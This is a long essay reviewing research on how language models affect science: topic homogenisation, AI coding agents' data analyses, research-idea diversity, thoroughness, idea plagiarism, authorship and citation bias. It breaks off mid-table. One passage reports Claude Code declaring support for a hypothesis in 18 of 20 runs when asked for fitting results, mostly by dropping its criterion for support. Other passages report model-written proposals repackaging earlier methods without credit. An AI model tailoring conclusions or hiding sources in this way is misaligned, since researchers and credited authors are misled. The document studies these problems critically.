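Two studies compared the full text of papers from before and after ChatGPT, and they seem to disagree. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of topics in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 by how much the vocabulary of random pairs of papers overlapped. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the decline began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

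Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike at a faster rate after 2022. But Bekkerman and colleagues found that many of the shared phrases were standard statements about licences, data and authors' contributions, which journals increasingly print in the same form. When they removed 105 such phrases, most of the change disappeared.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, found that the average share of a paper's text that closely matched the content of earlier papers, but in different words, rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. For each of eight fields and each year, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the previous five years. They always used 3,000 earlier papers so that the growth of the literature could not create extra matches. In 2025, a quarter of papers contained at least one matching passage. Only about 5% of the matched pairs of papers had a citation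 linking them.

Much of this could be a change in wording, because a model can make writing more uniform without changing its meaning. Nature Asia reports that Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite thousands of texts and found that this cut the variation in writing complexity by 21–50% while mostly preserving the meaning. So Doron-Arad and Mossel also had a language model pick out the matched pairs of passages that made essentially the same scientific claim. It found 139 such pairs in 2025, compared with an average of about 26 a year in 2015–2020.

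The two results can both be true. Two random papers in a field have almost nothing in common, and that would still be so if each contained one paragraph that resembled somebody else's. A field can therefore cover as many topics as ever while more of its papers repeat a recent claim. Bekkerman and colleagues' measure is more relevant to the worry that scientists will all pursue the same questions, and it gives that worry little support. Doron-Arad and Mossel think language models may have sped up the increase they found, but models can't have started it, because it began in 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

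### Forty analyses of the same data

Researchers also use AI agents to analyse data, which could make the analyses in a field less varied. Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams of social scientists the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task 20 times to each of two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

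Alizadeh and colleagues compared statistical analyses by a sample of 20 human teams, Codex and Claude Code. The human teams ran an average of 16 analyses each, Codex ran 18 and Claude Code ran 53. The researchers scored how far pairs of analyses overlapped on 174 choices, such as which countries to include, with 1 meaning identical choices. The typical overlap was about 0.45 within the human group, about the same within Claude Code's analyses, and 0.70 within Codex's. The agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human teams'.

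Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the two agents, Claude Code and Codex, matched or exceeded the variety of human methods. This is true of Claude Code, but Codex matched people only in how many analyses it ran. Even Claude Code's variety may lie mostly within each run. If every run tries the same 50 or so versions of an analysis, 20 researchers who use it will all get the same list. The two agents' analyses also resembled each other more than they resembled people's.

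The agents were clearly narrower than the human teams in their choice of countries. Half of Claude Code's runs used only the 13 countries from an earlier study by Brady and Finnigan, compared with a quarter of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's did. If everyone used these agents, social scientists would learn less about whether the result holds in Eastern Europe.

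The agents' conclusions were easier to change than their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues told them to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, mostly by leaving out any rule for what would count as support. Codex's count rose from three to five. A field whose members all hope for the same answer could end up with uniform conclusions from quite varied analyses. The experiment can't show whether agents would choose the same questions, because Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the question.

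### Giving researchers different ideas

Si and colleagues' system removes repeated ideas from one researcher's list, but it can't compare them with the ideas other researchers received. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first measured how often different researchers receive the same idea. They gave Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the biographies and paper titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one idea for each. Two pairs of researchers received nearly the same idea, in both cases about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. The other 20 ideas were distinct. This is less duplication than one might expect from the warnings about homogenisation, but ideas became more alike as more people were added to the study.

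Their remedy, DivAlign, has four steps. A model reads up to 15 of a researcher's papers and notes the direction of the work, the tools and data the researcher has built, and the gaps the papers leave. It proposes five ideas that suit this profile. It then scores each idea from 0 to 1 on whether the researcher could carry it out, could judge the relevant literature and would learn something new, and averages the three scores. Finally, the system chooses one idea for each researcher. It starts with the best match, then repeatedly adds the idea whose score is highest after subtracting 0.2 times its similarity to the closest idea already chosen.

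Suppose one ecologist already has the rush-hour idea. For a second ecologist, an idea's score is its fit minus 0.2 times its similarity to the rush-hour idea. A near-copy of the rush-hour idea has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.90, so it scores 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62. An idea about people putting out seed has a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.40, so it scores 0.75 − 0.08 = 0.67. She receives the seed idea because it scores higher.

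Xu and colleagues tested DivAlign on 95 AI researchers. With short profiles and one idea each, the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour was 0.704. Detailed profiles and a choice of five ideas reduced this to 0.663, and taking other people's ideas into account reduced it further to 0.608. Fit barely changed in the last step, falling from 0.774 to 0.773.

However, a model scored the fit, and nobody asked the 95 researchers whether they would want to pursue their ideas. Sixteen human experts preferred DivAlign's sets of ideas to the simple method's for variety and quality, but they didn't judge fit. The ideas became more alike when Xu and colleagues switched to a stronger model to write them, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

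The system also has to see everyone's ideas, but rival laboratories keep their plans to themselves. A company with many scientific users could compare their plans without showing them to other users, if scientists trusted the company with them. Giving the model varied personas, or requiring researchers to write down their own ideas first, is less precise but requires no coordination.

### Why faster research can be less thorough

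Even a model that never made a mistake could change how scientists spend their time. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) assume a model that saves time at almost no cost and adds no errors. They ask what a scientist would do to get the most value from her time.

Their mathematics comes from studies of how animals forage. A blackbird eating berries from a bush finds them more and more slowly as they run out. It should leave when the bush yields fewer berries a minute than the bird could average elsewhere, counting the time spent flying between bushes. If the bushes are close together, it should leave each one sooner, with more berries still on it.

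In the model, a project begins with a discovery phase of length s, in which the researcher forms a hypothesis, gathers preliminary data and learns the project's value, v. She then drops the project or develops it. To publish, she must spend some time, a, on required work such as making figures and formatting. She can also spend extra time, b, on improvements such as follow-up experiments. After a total development time of t = a + b, she has gained v × u(t), where u is thoroughness, the share of the project's possible value that she has realised. Thoroughness rises towards 1, but each extra month adds less than the one before.

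Her long-run return, λ, is the average value she gains per month over many projects:

λ = average of v × u(t) ÷ (s + average development time)

A dropped project adds nothing to the top of this fraction but still adds s to the bottom. λ is also the value of a month of her time, because she could spend that month on other projects. She should therefore keep improving a project until another month would add less than λ, and drop any project that would yield less than λ per month of development.

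If a model shortens discovery, a researcher finishes projects faster and λ rises. She becomes choosier because weaker projects are no longer worth her time. She also stops improving the good ones sooner, because she could now gain more by spending another month elsewhere.

Shortening the required work also raises λ, which makes her less thorough. But each paper then takes less time to publish, and Duede and colleagues prove that for borderline projects this effect outweighs the rise in λ. She therefore publishes some projects that she would have dropped.

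Speeding up the extra development, by contrast, leads her to take each project further. If extra development goes twice as fast, each month of it achieves twice as much. λ also rises, but it less than doubles because the rest of her work takes as long as before. Another month of extra development is therefore more worthwhile than it was.

### A worked example

Suppose a project's thoroughness is u = 1 − e^(−(t − a)), where t is the total time spent in months and a is the time the required work takes, which is one month. Each month of extra work then closes about 63% of the remaining gap to full thoroughness. Half of all projects have a value v of 4, and half have a value of 10. The researcher stops when more work would add value at the rate λ per month. This happens after b = ln(v/λ) months of extra work, when her thoroughness is 1 − λ/v.

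With four months of discovery, λ is about 0.88. She spends 2.43 extra months on a strong project and reaches 91% of its value, or 9.12. She spends 1.52 extra months on a weak one and reaches 78%, or 3.12. The average gain is 6.12, and the average project takes 4 + 1 + 1.97 = 6.97 months. Dividing the gain by the time gives 0.88, which matches λ.

If discovery takes one month, λ rises to about 1.74. A weak project would now earn 2.26 in 1.83 months of development, but those months are worth 3.19 elsewhere, so she drops it. She develops a strong project for 2.75 months and reaches 83% of its value, or 8.26. Half of her projects are strong, so she needs an average of two months of discovery to find one. Each strong project therefore takes an average of 4.75 months in total and earns 8.26, or about 1.74 per month, which matches λ.

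The table adds two cases. In one, extra work goes twice as fast. In the other, discovery takes one month and required work takes a quarter of a month.

| Case | λ | Strong project | Weak project | Months per paper | Average value of a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.88 | 91% | 78% | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Faster discovery | 1.74 | 83% | dropped | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Faster extra work | 1.04 | 95% | 87% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
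| Faster discovery and required work | 2.08 | 79% | 48% | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Faster discovery alone looks good for science in this example, because her papers are worth more on average and she publishes them more often. In the last case, the weak projects come back half finished. She publishes almost three times as many papers as at the start. The average paper is worth less, but she still produces more value per month than in any other case.

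The model may understate the harm, because it counts unfinished work only as value that the researcher doesn't collect. Suppose the ecologist skips the follow-up that would have ruled out street lighting. Other laboratories may then spend years building on a wrong explanation, and she bears none of that loss. The model also leaves out any reaction from journals and employers. If editors required the follow-up, she could no longer skip it.

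### More papers, but are they worse?

Scientists who use language models seem to write more papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and used word patterns in abstracts to detect help from a model. Compared with similar authors who hadn't started using a model, those who had increased their output by 36% in a repository mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% in one for biology, and 60% in SSRN. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites Kwon and Yang, who studied more than 218,000 computer science papers and also found that output rose after ChatGPT appeared.

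Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that using a language model caused the rise in output. Authors may turn to a language model when they have several papers to write, and someone who posts more papers has more chances of being flagged by the detector. A rise in output is also weak support for Duede and colleagues' model, because every kind of speed-up in the table produces more papers, including the kind that makes papers more thorough.

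Kusumegi and colleagues' findings on quality are more informative. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. This would happen if language models made it easy to write up weak projects in impressive prose, as the model predicts when required work gets faster. But authors with weak projects may just rely on AI more, and the study didn't measure whether the same scientists had become less thorough.

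In the same data, authors who adopted language models went on to cite more books and more recent work than before, which suggests they were reading more widely. Wider reading doesn't guarantee more varied questions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models send everyone to the same few sources.

Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average number of tables and figures per paper kept rising after 2022, with only minor fluctuations. This may suggest that scientists are not skipping follow-up experiments on a large scale. But software has also made figures easier to produce, so a paper could have more of them and still omit an important experiment. A proper test would count individual scientists' follow-up experiments and robustness checks before and after they started using a language model.

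Duede and colleagues' model suggests that the effects will differ between fields. In a field that works with existing data, much of the extra development is computing, which agents can do quickly. Claude Code ran 53 analyses of the immigration data, compared with 16 for a typical human team. Checking on that scale used to be too tedious, so papers in such fields could become more thorough. For the ecologist, extra development means recording blackbirds for another spring. A model can shorten her search for a hypothesis and the writing of her paper, but she still has to wait a year for the second spring, and she could have started another project in that time.

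## Who gets credit when the idea comes from a model?

An idea that a language model presents as new may already belong to a researcher it does not cite. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found that about a quarter of 50 model-written research documents closely matched earlier work or borrowed heavily from it, though they did not run the same test on human-written documents. When an idea is new, researchers disagree about who should get credit for it. Most journals refuse to list a model as an author, but Anthropic has listed Claude as an author on some of the company's own papers.

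### How an idea loses its author

Idea plagiarism means presenting another person's idea or method as new, without credit, even in different words. Language models can produce this kind of plagiarism. A model learns a method well if hundreds of papers, tutorials and programs use it, but many of those texts don't say who invented it. The model can therefore reproduce every step correctly and still omit the inventor. Prompts that ask for something new probably make this worse, because papers that announce a new method usually give it a new name, and the model may do the same with an old one.

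Giving a model papers to work from doesn't ensure that those papers get credit. Si and colleagues' system supplied the model with abstracts, but its proposal template had no field for references, so a user could be shown a method from one of those abstracts without being told where it came from.

Suppose an ornithologist once compared robins' song on Sundays and weekdays and called it a study of "commuter noise avoidance". An ecologist now gets the same comparison for blackbirds from a model, under the name "traffic-schedule test". She searches for that phrase, finds nothing and concludes that the idea is new. The model has no record of which training texts shaped its answer, so if she asked where the idea came from, it would generate a plausible reply that might name the robin paper, a better-known paper on birdsong or a paper that doesn't exist.

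### Looking for the original

The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study judged how novel the ideas seemed and had no particular reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 researchers in natural language processing to assume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with Si and colleagues' system, on topics the researchers specialised in. Four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by an early version of the AI Scientist.

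The experts considered only work available by April 2024, the training data cutoff of the model that generated the proposals. Whenever an expert gave a score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the researchers who wrote the suspected source and adjusted the score based on their reply.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Confirmed by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 | 7 |
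| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | The method resembles earlier work, with no exact match | 16 | n/a |
| 2 | The method slightly resembles earlier work | 14 | n/a |
| 1 | The document is completely original | 2 | n/a |

The 12 confirmed cases are 24% of the documents, and another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the source authors for the other six documents that scored 4 or 5. Counting those six would raise the 24% to 36%.

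The source authors didn't accept every accusation. The figures imply that they ruled on 18 documents and lowered the scores of six to a 3 or a 2. If they had also rejected a third of the six unanswered cases, the total would be 16 documents, or 32%. But 50 documents is a small sample, and the 24% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%. The experts also chose three of the five proposals on their topic, and may have picked ones that looked familiar.

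One confirmed case was an example proposal in Si and colleagues' own paper. The proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was a way to measure how sure a language model is of its answer. The method corresponds step by step to one that Lin, Trivedi and Sun published in 2023. The proposal has a "resonance graph" where the 2023 paper has a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected.

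Gupta and Pruthi raise the possibility that the model had learned to disguise existing work. Training that rewards original-sounding text could have the same effect without any disguise, and the study's results can't distinguish between the two explanations. A close match also doesn't prove that the model drew on that particular paper, because people sometimes invent the same method independently, but Lin, Trivedi and Sun deserve a citation either way.

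### Why software misses it

Si and colleagues' system already had a plagiarism check. A model searched a database for papers similar to each proposal and compared the proposal with the ten closest. If the model classed any of them as substantially the same, the system discarded the proposal. The check removed only about 1% of proposals, and the documents that scored 5 in Gupta and Pruthi's study had all passed a check of this kind.

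Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as proposals and disguise the copying. They then tested several ways of detecting it.

| Method | Copied proposals detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, searching for papers | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for papers | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, without searching | 32.7% |
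| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without searching | 1.3% |
| OpenScholar | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0 of 36 |

The models usually identified a copy when given the original, so the hard part is finding the original. Turnitin looks for matching text, which a thorough rewrite removes, and OpenScholar was built to answer questions, not detect plagiarism. Real cases should be harder to detect because they can draw on several papers, while each test proposal copied only one.

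However, the test contained only copied proposals, so a program that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%. Before using such a program, a university would need to know how often it flags original work as plagiarism. The models tested also date from 2024, and newer ones probably search better.

The ecologist can improve her search by looking for the steps of the test instead of its name. Searching for "birdsong on weekdays and weekends" might lead her to the robin paper when "traffic-schedule test" does not. She could also ask an ornithologist to assume that someone has already done the study, which is roughly the instruction that worked for Gupta and Pruthi.

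### What a human baseline would show

Sakana AI, the company that made The AI Scientist, replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions common among human authors. This is plausible, since Doron-Arad and Mossel found that papers repeated earlier claims in new words before ChatGPT existed, and that few of the matching papers cited each other. Human authors forget where they read things, and they also miss papers that use different terms.

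To find out whether models are worse than people, researchers would have to repeat the study with human-written proposals mixed in. They would give the experts the same instruction for every proposal, without revealing whether a person or a model wrote it, and would again ask the source authors for their view. Both kinds of proposal would also need the same chance to cite earlier work, because a template without references makes all borrowing look concealed.

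If the true rates were 24% for models and 12% for people, a study would need about 160 documents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so 50 of each would not be enough.

A human rate near 24% would mean that Gupta and Pruthi had mostly measured how researchers in this field treat each other's ideas. Models could still increase total uncredited borrowing, because a system that writes thousands of ideas can repeat far more of other people's work than a person can. A human rate near 5% would suggest that the models, or the way people prompt them, are the cause. Until someone does this study, the 24% figure is good evidence that users need to look for sources, but not that models plagiarise more than people.

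### Copying without knowing it

If the ecologist publishes the Sunday test without citing the robin study, she takes credit for someone else's idea without realising it. The ornithologist loses a citation whatever the ecologist intended. The ecologist's intentions do matter for punishment, because a scientist found to have committed research misconduct can lose a grant or a job. Copyright doesn't help the ornithologist, because it protects wording, not ideas.

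Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) explain in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that under US federal policy, an institution can find misconduct if a scientist acted recklessly, even without intent. They consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. But they acknowledge that a misconduct charge over an AI agent's actions would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on distinguishing recklessness from negligence.

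Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* reports that Hosseini and Resnik have also proposed rewriting definitions of misconduct to state that a person can commit it while using generative AI. Hosseini's reason is that people who don't do their own background research may not know that the tool's output is plagiarised.

Requiring researchers to review a model's output would catch an invented reference, but a borrowed idea may contain no sign of its origin. Blame should therefore depend more on how hard the researcher looked for the source than on whether she found it. The ecologist is reckless if she pastes the proposal into a grant application without searching. But if she searches for the steps under several names, asks an ornithologist and still misses the robin paper, she has made an honest mistake, and a published correction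 crediting that paper should be enough. Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism researcher in Berlin, thinks idea plagiarism is almost impossible to prove, so a record of the search would also protect honest researchers from false accusations.

### Can a model be an author?

Suppose nobody has done the Sunday test before, and the ecologist contributed only the question. Several papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release, and most journals then banned the practice. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the range of opinion at the time. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it made a substantial contribution, while Thorp wanted no AI use in manuscripts at all.

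The main argument against AI authors is that an author must answer for the paper. Resnik and colleagues compare an AI agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent who failed to supervise is morally responsible, because only the parent can understand a duty and act on it. In their view, AI agents likewise cause results without being responsible for them. They accept that philosophers disagree about this and that future systems might qualify as morally responsible.

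The argument holds whether or not we settle what moral agency is. If someone questions the blackbird data in five years, a person can explain what happened, testify in an investigation or lose a job. By then the company may have withdrawn the model, and as far as anyone knows, no penalty would matter to the model.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, replies that many human authors can't answer for their papers either. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work. But in a large medical trial, the person who analysed the data may hardly understand the hypothesis, and sometimes nobody can vouch for the whole paper. Levy suggests that journals could drop this requirement and accept AI authors, enforce it and remove many human authors, or ask authors to answer only for their own contributions.

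The last of these is the most sensible, and Levy notes that it would change current practice least. It would still exclude AI systems, since they can't take responsibility for even part of a paper. It is also compatible with Resnik and colleagues' main reply to such proposals, that someone has to be accountable when data turn out to be flawed. Levy is right that journals ask too much of human authors, but that is a weak reason to exempt models from the requirements altogether.

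Credit is harder to assign when an AI agent does nearly all the work and nobody has contributed enough to be an author. Resnik and colleagues want people to take a larger part from the start. If they don't, someone could still audit the data or repeat an experiment. The paper would then have an accountable author, but that person's contribution would be checking a machine's idea.

In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock describes authorship as less about writing the text than about authorising the paper as a fair account of the evidence. By that standard, the ecologist can put her name on the Sunday test if she has checked it. But hiring committees also treat a name on a paper as evidence that the person can think of good questions. If she doesn't say that the question came from a model, they will overrate her at the expense of applicants who thought of their own questions.

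### Bylines in 2026

Mathematicians have gone furthest in working out rules for credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a September 2025 conference, and a working group published it in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and 4,445 people have signed it. It reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. Because AI tools are known to attribute ideas badly, it also asks authors to make a "proactive effort" to find and credit the sources behind a result, and to say so in the paper if they can't trace them.

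The duty to trace sources matters more for fairness than the ban on AI authors, because the ornithologist with the robin study gets credit from a citation, not from Claude's absence from the byline. But the Declaration has no way to make authors search for sources, and a sentence admitting that the sources are unknown could become a routine disclaimer. In the blog post *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman thinks credit for human contributions may inevitably get diluted as AI-generated proofs multiply, and finds nothing in the recommendations to prevent it.

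AI companies follow other conventions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. A company can correct its papers and be sued, so OpenAI's practice partly meets the demand for accountability, but a reader can't tell from a company's name which person understands the argument. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on over 600 replies from mathematicians, says the traditional norm is that authors understand the argument, have verified it and take full responsibility for it.

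Listing Claude as an author gives readers more information about where the work came from, but Claude can't be accountable in the way that Resnik and colleagues require. Listing Claude also gives it credit that it has no use for. Researchers need credit to get jobs and grants, whereas Anthropic benefits from Claude's reputation.

Bronder (2026) is the sole author of *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* and accepts responsibility for it, but he acknowledges several models as "full research participants" and lists what each did. For example, ChatGPT drafted and revised the paper, while Claude models reviewed the statistics.

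### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof, but the check does not show where the method came from.

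The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a closely related result with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* that Buckmaster also claims his use of OpenAI's Codex influenced the company's direction.

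*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to the other research and says neither its researchers nor its agents looked at the mathematicians' private data. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) adds that OpenAI rules out any influence on its model from Buckmaster's prompts in the two months before the announcement.

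Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reports that mathematicians working on related results had used Codex for months, including with unpublished drafts. OpenAI initially said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. Popular AI also notes there is no evidence that their private work trained the model behind the proof.

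Buckmaster describes two ways an idea could have reached OpenAI, through people or through data, and they need different evidence. If someone at OpenAI heard that a certain approach was working, the company could have decided where to send 10,000 agents from that alone, even if nobody there ever opened a draft. Alternatively, text from Codex sessions could have become training material. De-identifying that text would not settle the question of credit, because it protects privacy by removing the names that a fair citation needs.

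### What records could settle it?

| Question | Useful records | Who should have them |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI staff know about the method before they chose it? | Dated messages, meeting notes and project plans | OpenAI |
| Did staff or agents open the mathematicians' files? | Logs of access to Codex data | OpenAI |
| Did Codex sessions enter the training data? | Dated lists of training data, with their origins | OpenAI |
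| Did the agents find the method themselves? | Their first instructions and complete logs | OpenAI |
| What had Buckmaster and Alpöge worked out, and when? | Dated drafts and Codex sessions | Buckmaster and Alpöge |

The agents' first instructions would be especially useful. If OpenAI's staff told the agents to try the disputed method, we would then need to know where the staff got it. If the method first appears halfway through the logs, after many failed attempts at other methods, the agents probably reached it without a hint from staff, although it could still have come from the training data.

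OpenAI could help test that last possibility by giving the same problem to a version of the model that finished training before the mathematicians' first relevant Codex session. If that version found the method without a hint, the private work was not necessary for the solution, though it could still have made the solution faster. A failure would prove little, because another run might have succeeded.

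OpenAI holds most of these records, and a company can't clear itself by describing evidence that only it can see. It also wouldn't want to give its training data to a mathematician at Anthropic. An independent examiner, bound to secrecy, could inspect both sides' records and publish only the conclusions. Mathematicians would still have to compare the two methods, since any step that had already been published is no evidence that one side took it from the other.

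Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* that Buckmaster and Alpöge later released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the same kind of blowup without an outside force. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew in September.

*AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) proposes that unpublished research should be protected by default and that nobody should exploit privileged access to other people's research information. Such a rule would help researchers who have no hope of getting an investigation. If the ecologist pastes her unpublished blackbird plan into a chatbot and a rival later receives the same idea, she will probably never find out whether her plan contributed to it.

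### Credit role by role

Statements about AI use are common, but many give little detail. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November 2026. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examines the statements in 160 papers. Most describe AI as a helper, and only 24 say it did research work largely on its own. Some are vague, such as "assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting the grammar or helping with the research itself.

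Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed statements of AI use. In his own, for example, he states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words he knew only by their definitions, and help with the bibliography, but did all the writing himself.

Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, propose a more systematic form, CRediT-AIR. It extends CRediT, a list of 14 research roles that many journals already use to record who did what. Alongside the people in each role, CRediT-AIR gives the AI tool and a score for its involvement:

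- 0: none
- 1: occasional suggestions
- 2: support for specific parts
- 3: a substantial contribution, with extensive human involvement
- 4: much of the activity, with active human involvement
- 5: nearly all of it, with little human intervention

They filled it in for their own paper. The table combines roles with identical entries.

| Roles | Bianchini | Coroama | AI score | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
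| Conceptualisation, methodology, validation | Yes | Yes | 2 | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Investigation | Yes | Yes | 3 | Claude |
| Writing the draft, reviewing and editing | Yes | Yes | 3 | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Formal analysis | No | Yes | 3 | Claude |
| Software, data curation, visualisation | No | Yes | 4 | Claude |
| Resources, supervision, administration, funding | Yes | No | 0 | None |

This is much clearer than "we used AI to assist with this paper", because a reader can see that Claude did much of the programming and that both researchers worked on the concept. CRediT-AIR doesn't make the tools authors, although Bianchini and Coroama suspect AI systems may become authors before long.

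Records of this kind could also show how credit is shifting among people. Bianchini and Coroama analysed the ordinary CRediT statements of 117,211 papers in the journal PLOS ONE. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a paper's authors credited with its ideas and design fell by 2.6 percentage points. For teams of ten, that is about one person fewer in every four papers. They found no clear change in teams whose members had all worked together before. Researchers may be asking a model for ideas they once got from a colleague, but the statements don't record who used a model, so the study can't show that models caused the change.

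For hypotheses, a score for each role is too coarse. If a model suggests the Sunday test in one sentence and the ecologist spends a month on the design, she could honestly give the model a 1 for conceptualisation, even though the paper rests on the idea in that sentence. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. It identifies the points in the record of a finished collaboration where the research changed direction. For each one, it quotes the decisive message and lists what the person and the AI contributed. It gives no overall AI share, because a conceptual correction and thousands of lines of code cannot be measured on the same scale.

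The ecologist's report would then quote the model's proposal to compare Sundays with weekdays. She would still have to find the robin paper to credit the ornithologist who had the idea first.

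## Whose work do the models surface, and who gains from using them?

When a language model suggests papers from memory, it mostly suggests famous ones. Tools that search for papers may do this less, and authors who use language models don't seem to cite famous work more than before. Audits disagree about gender bias, but the differences they find are small. Researchers who write in a second language seem to have gained the most so far, while many early-career mathematicians think their chances of an academic career have got worse.

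### From reading list to hypothesis

The ecologist is more likely to find the robin study if it is well known. Suppose it has six citations, while the main papers on street lighting and birdsong have hundreds. If she asks a model for background on dawn song, it will probably list the lighting papers. She reads them, learns how to measure light and sees which objections reviewers will raise. A lighting hypothesis now looks more promising to her than a traffic hypothesis, although she has never compared the evidence for the two.

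When she publishes, she cites the lighting papers again, which makes the next researcher even more likely to see them. Sociologists call this tendency of well-cited work to attract more citations the Matthew effect. It is much older than chatbots, and a paper may have hundreds of citations because it is good. But the invented references that Zhao and colleagues counted show that some authors copy models' reading lists into their papers, so models could strengthen the effect.

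The order of search results can matter too, because research agents search in several rounds, and what they read early affects what they look for next and when they stop. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave two models 200 questions from medical reviews and put either the supporting or the opposing studies at the top of the results. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for which side it supported and how strongly. The average score of the studies the models read differed by about 0.24 between the two orders, although the available studies were the same. Real search engines don't sort papers by their conclusions, but one that puts famous papers first could have a similar effect if those papers tend to agree.

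### Citing from memory

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, without search. About 43% of its roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a real publication. Of the matches, about 90% were among the most-cited 10% in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

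Checking references can skew a reading list toward famous papers, because models are more likely to get the details of those papers right. Suppose a model suggests ten famous papers and ten obscure ones, but only nine of the famous ones and two of the obscure ones exist. Deleting the rest raises the share of famous papers from 50% to 82%. To test whether such filtering explained their result, Algaba and colleagues compared the suggestions that existed with an equal number of the most-cited works from each paper's own reference list. The suggestions still had more citations.

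The suggestions were relevant, with titles about as close in meaning to the paper as those of its real references. But 28.7% of them came up for more than one paper, so GPT-4o often returned to the same well-known works. It had probably seen many of the 10,000 papers in training, since they dated from 1999 to 2021. That can't fully explain its preference for well-known works, because Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues found a similar preference using AI conference papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended (*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*).

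More accurate models may favour famous work even more. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, again without search. The table shows six of the models. A typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100 citations, and about 50–55% of the literature is free to read.

| Model | Invented references | Median citations of real references | Real references free to read |
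|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1,036 | 91.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 1,133 | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 668 | 85.8% |
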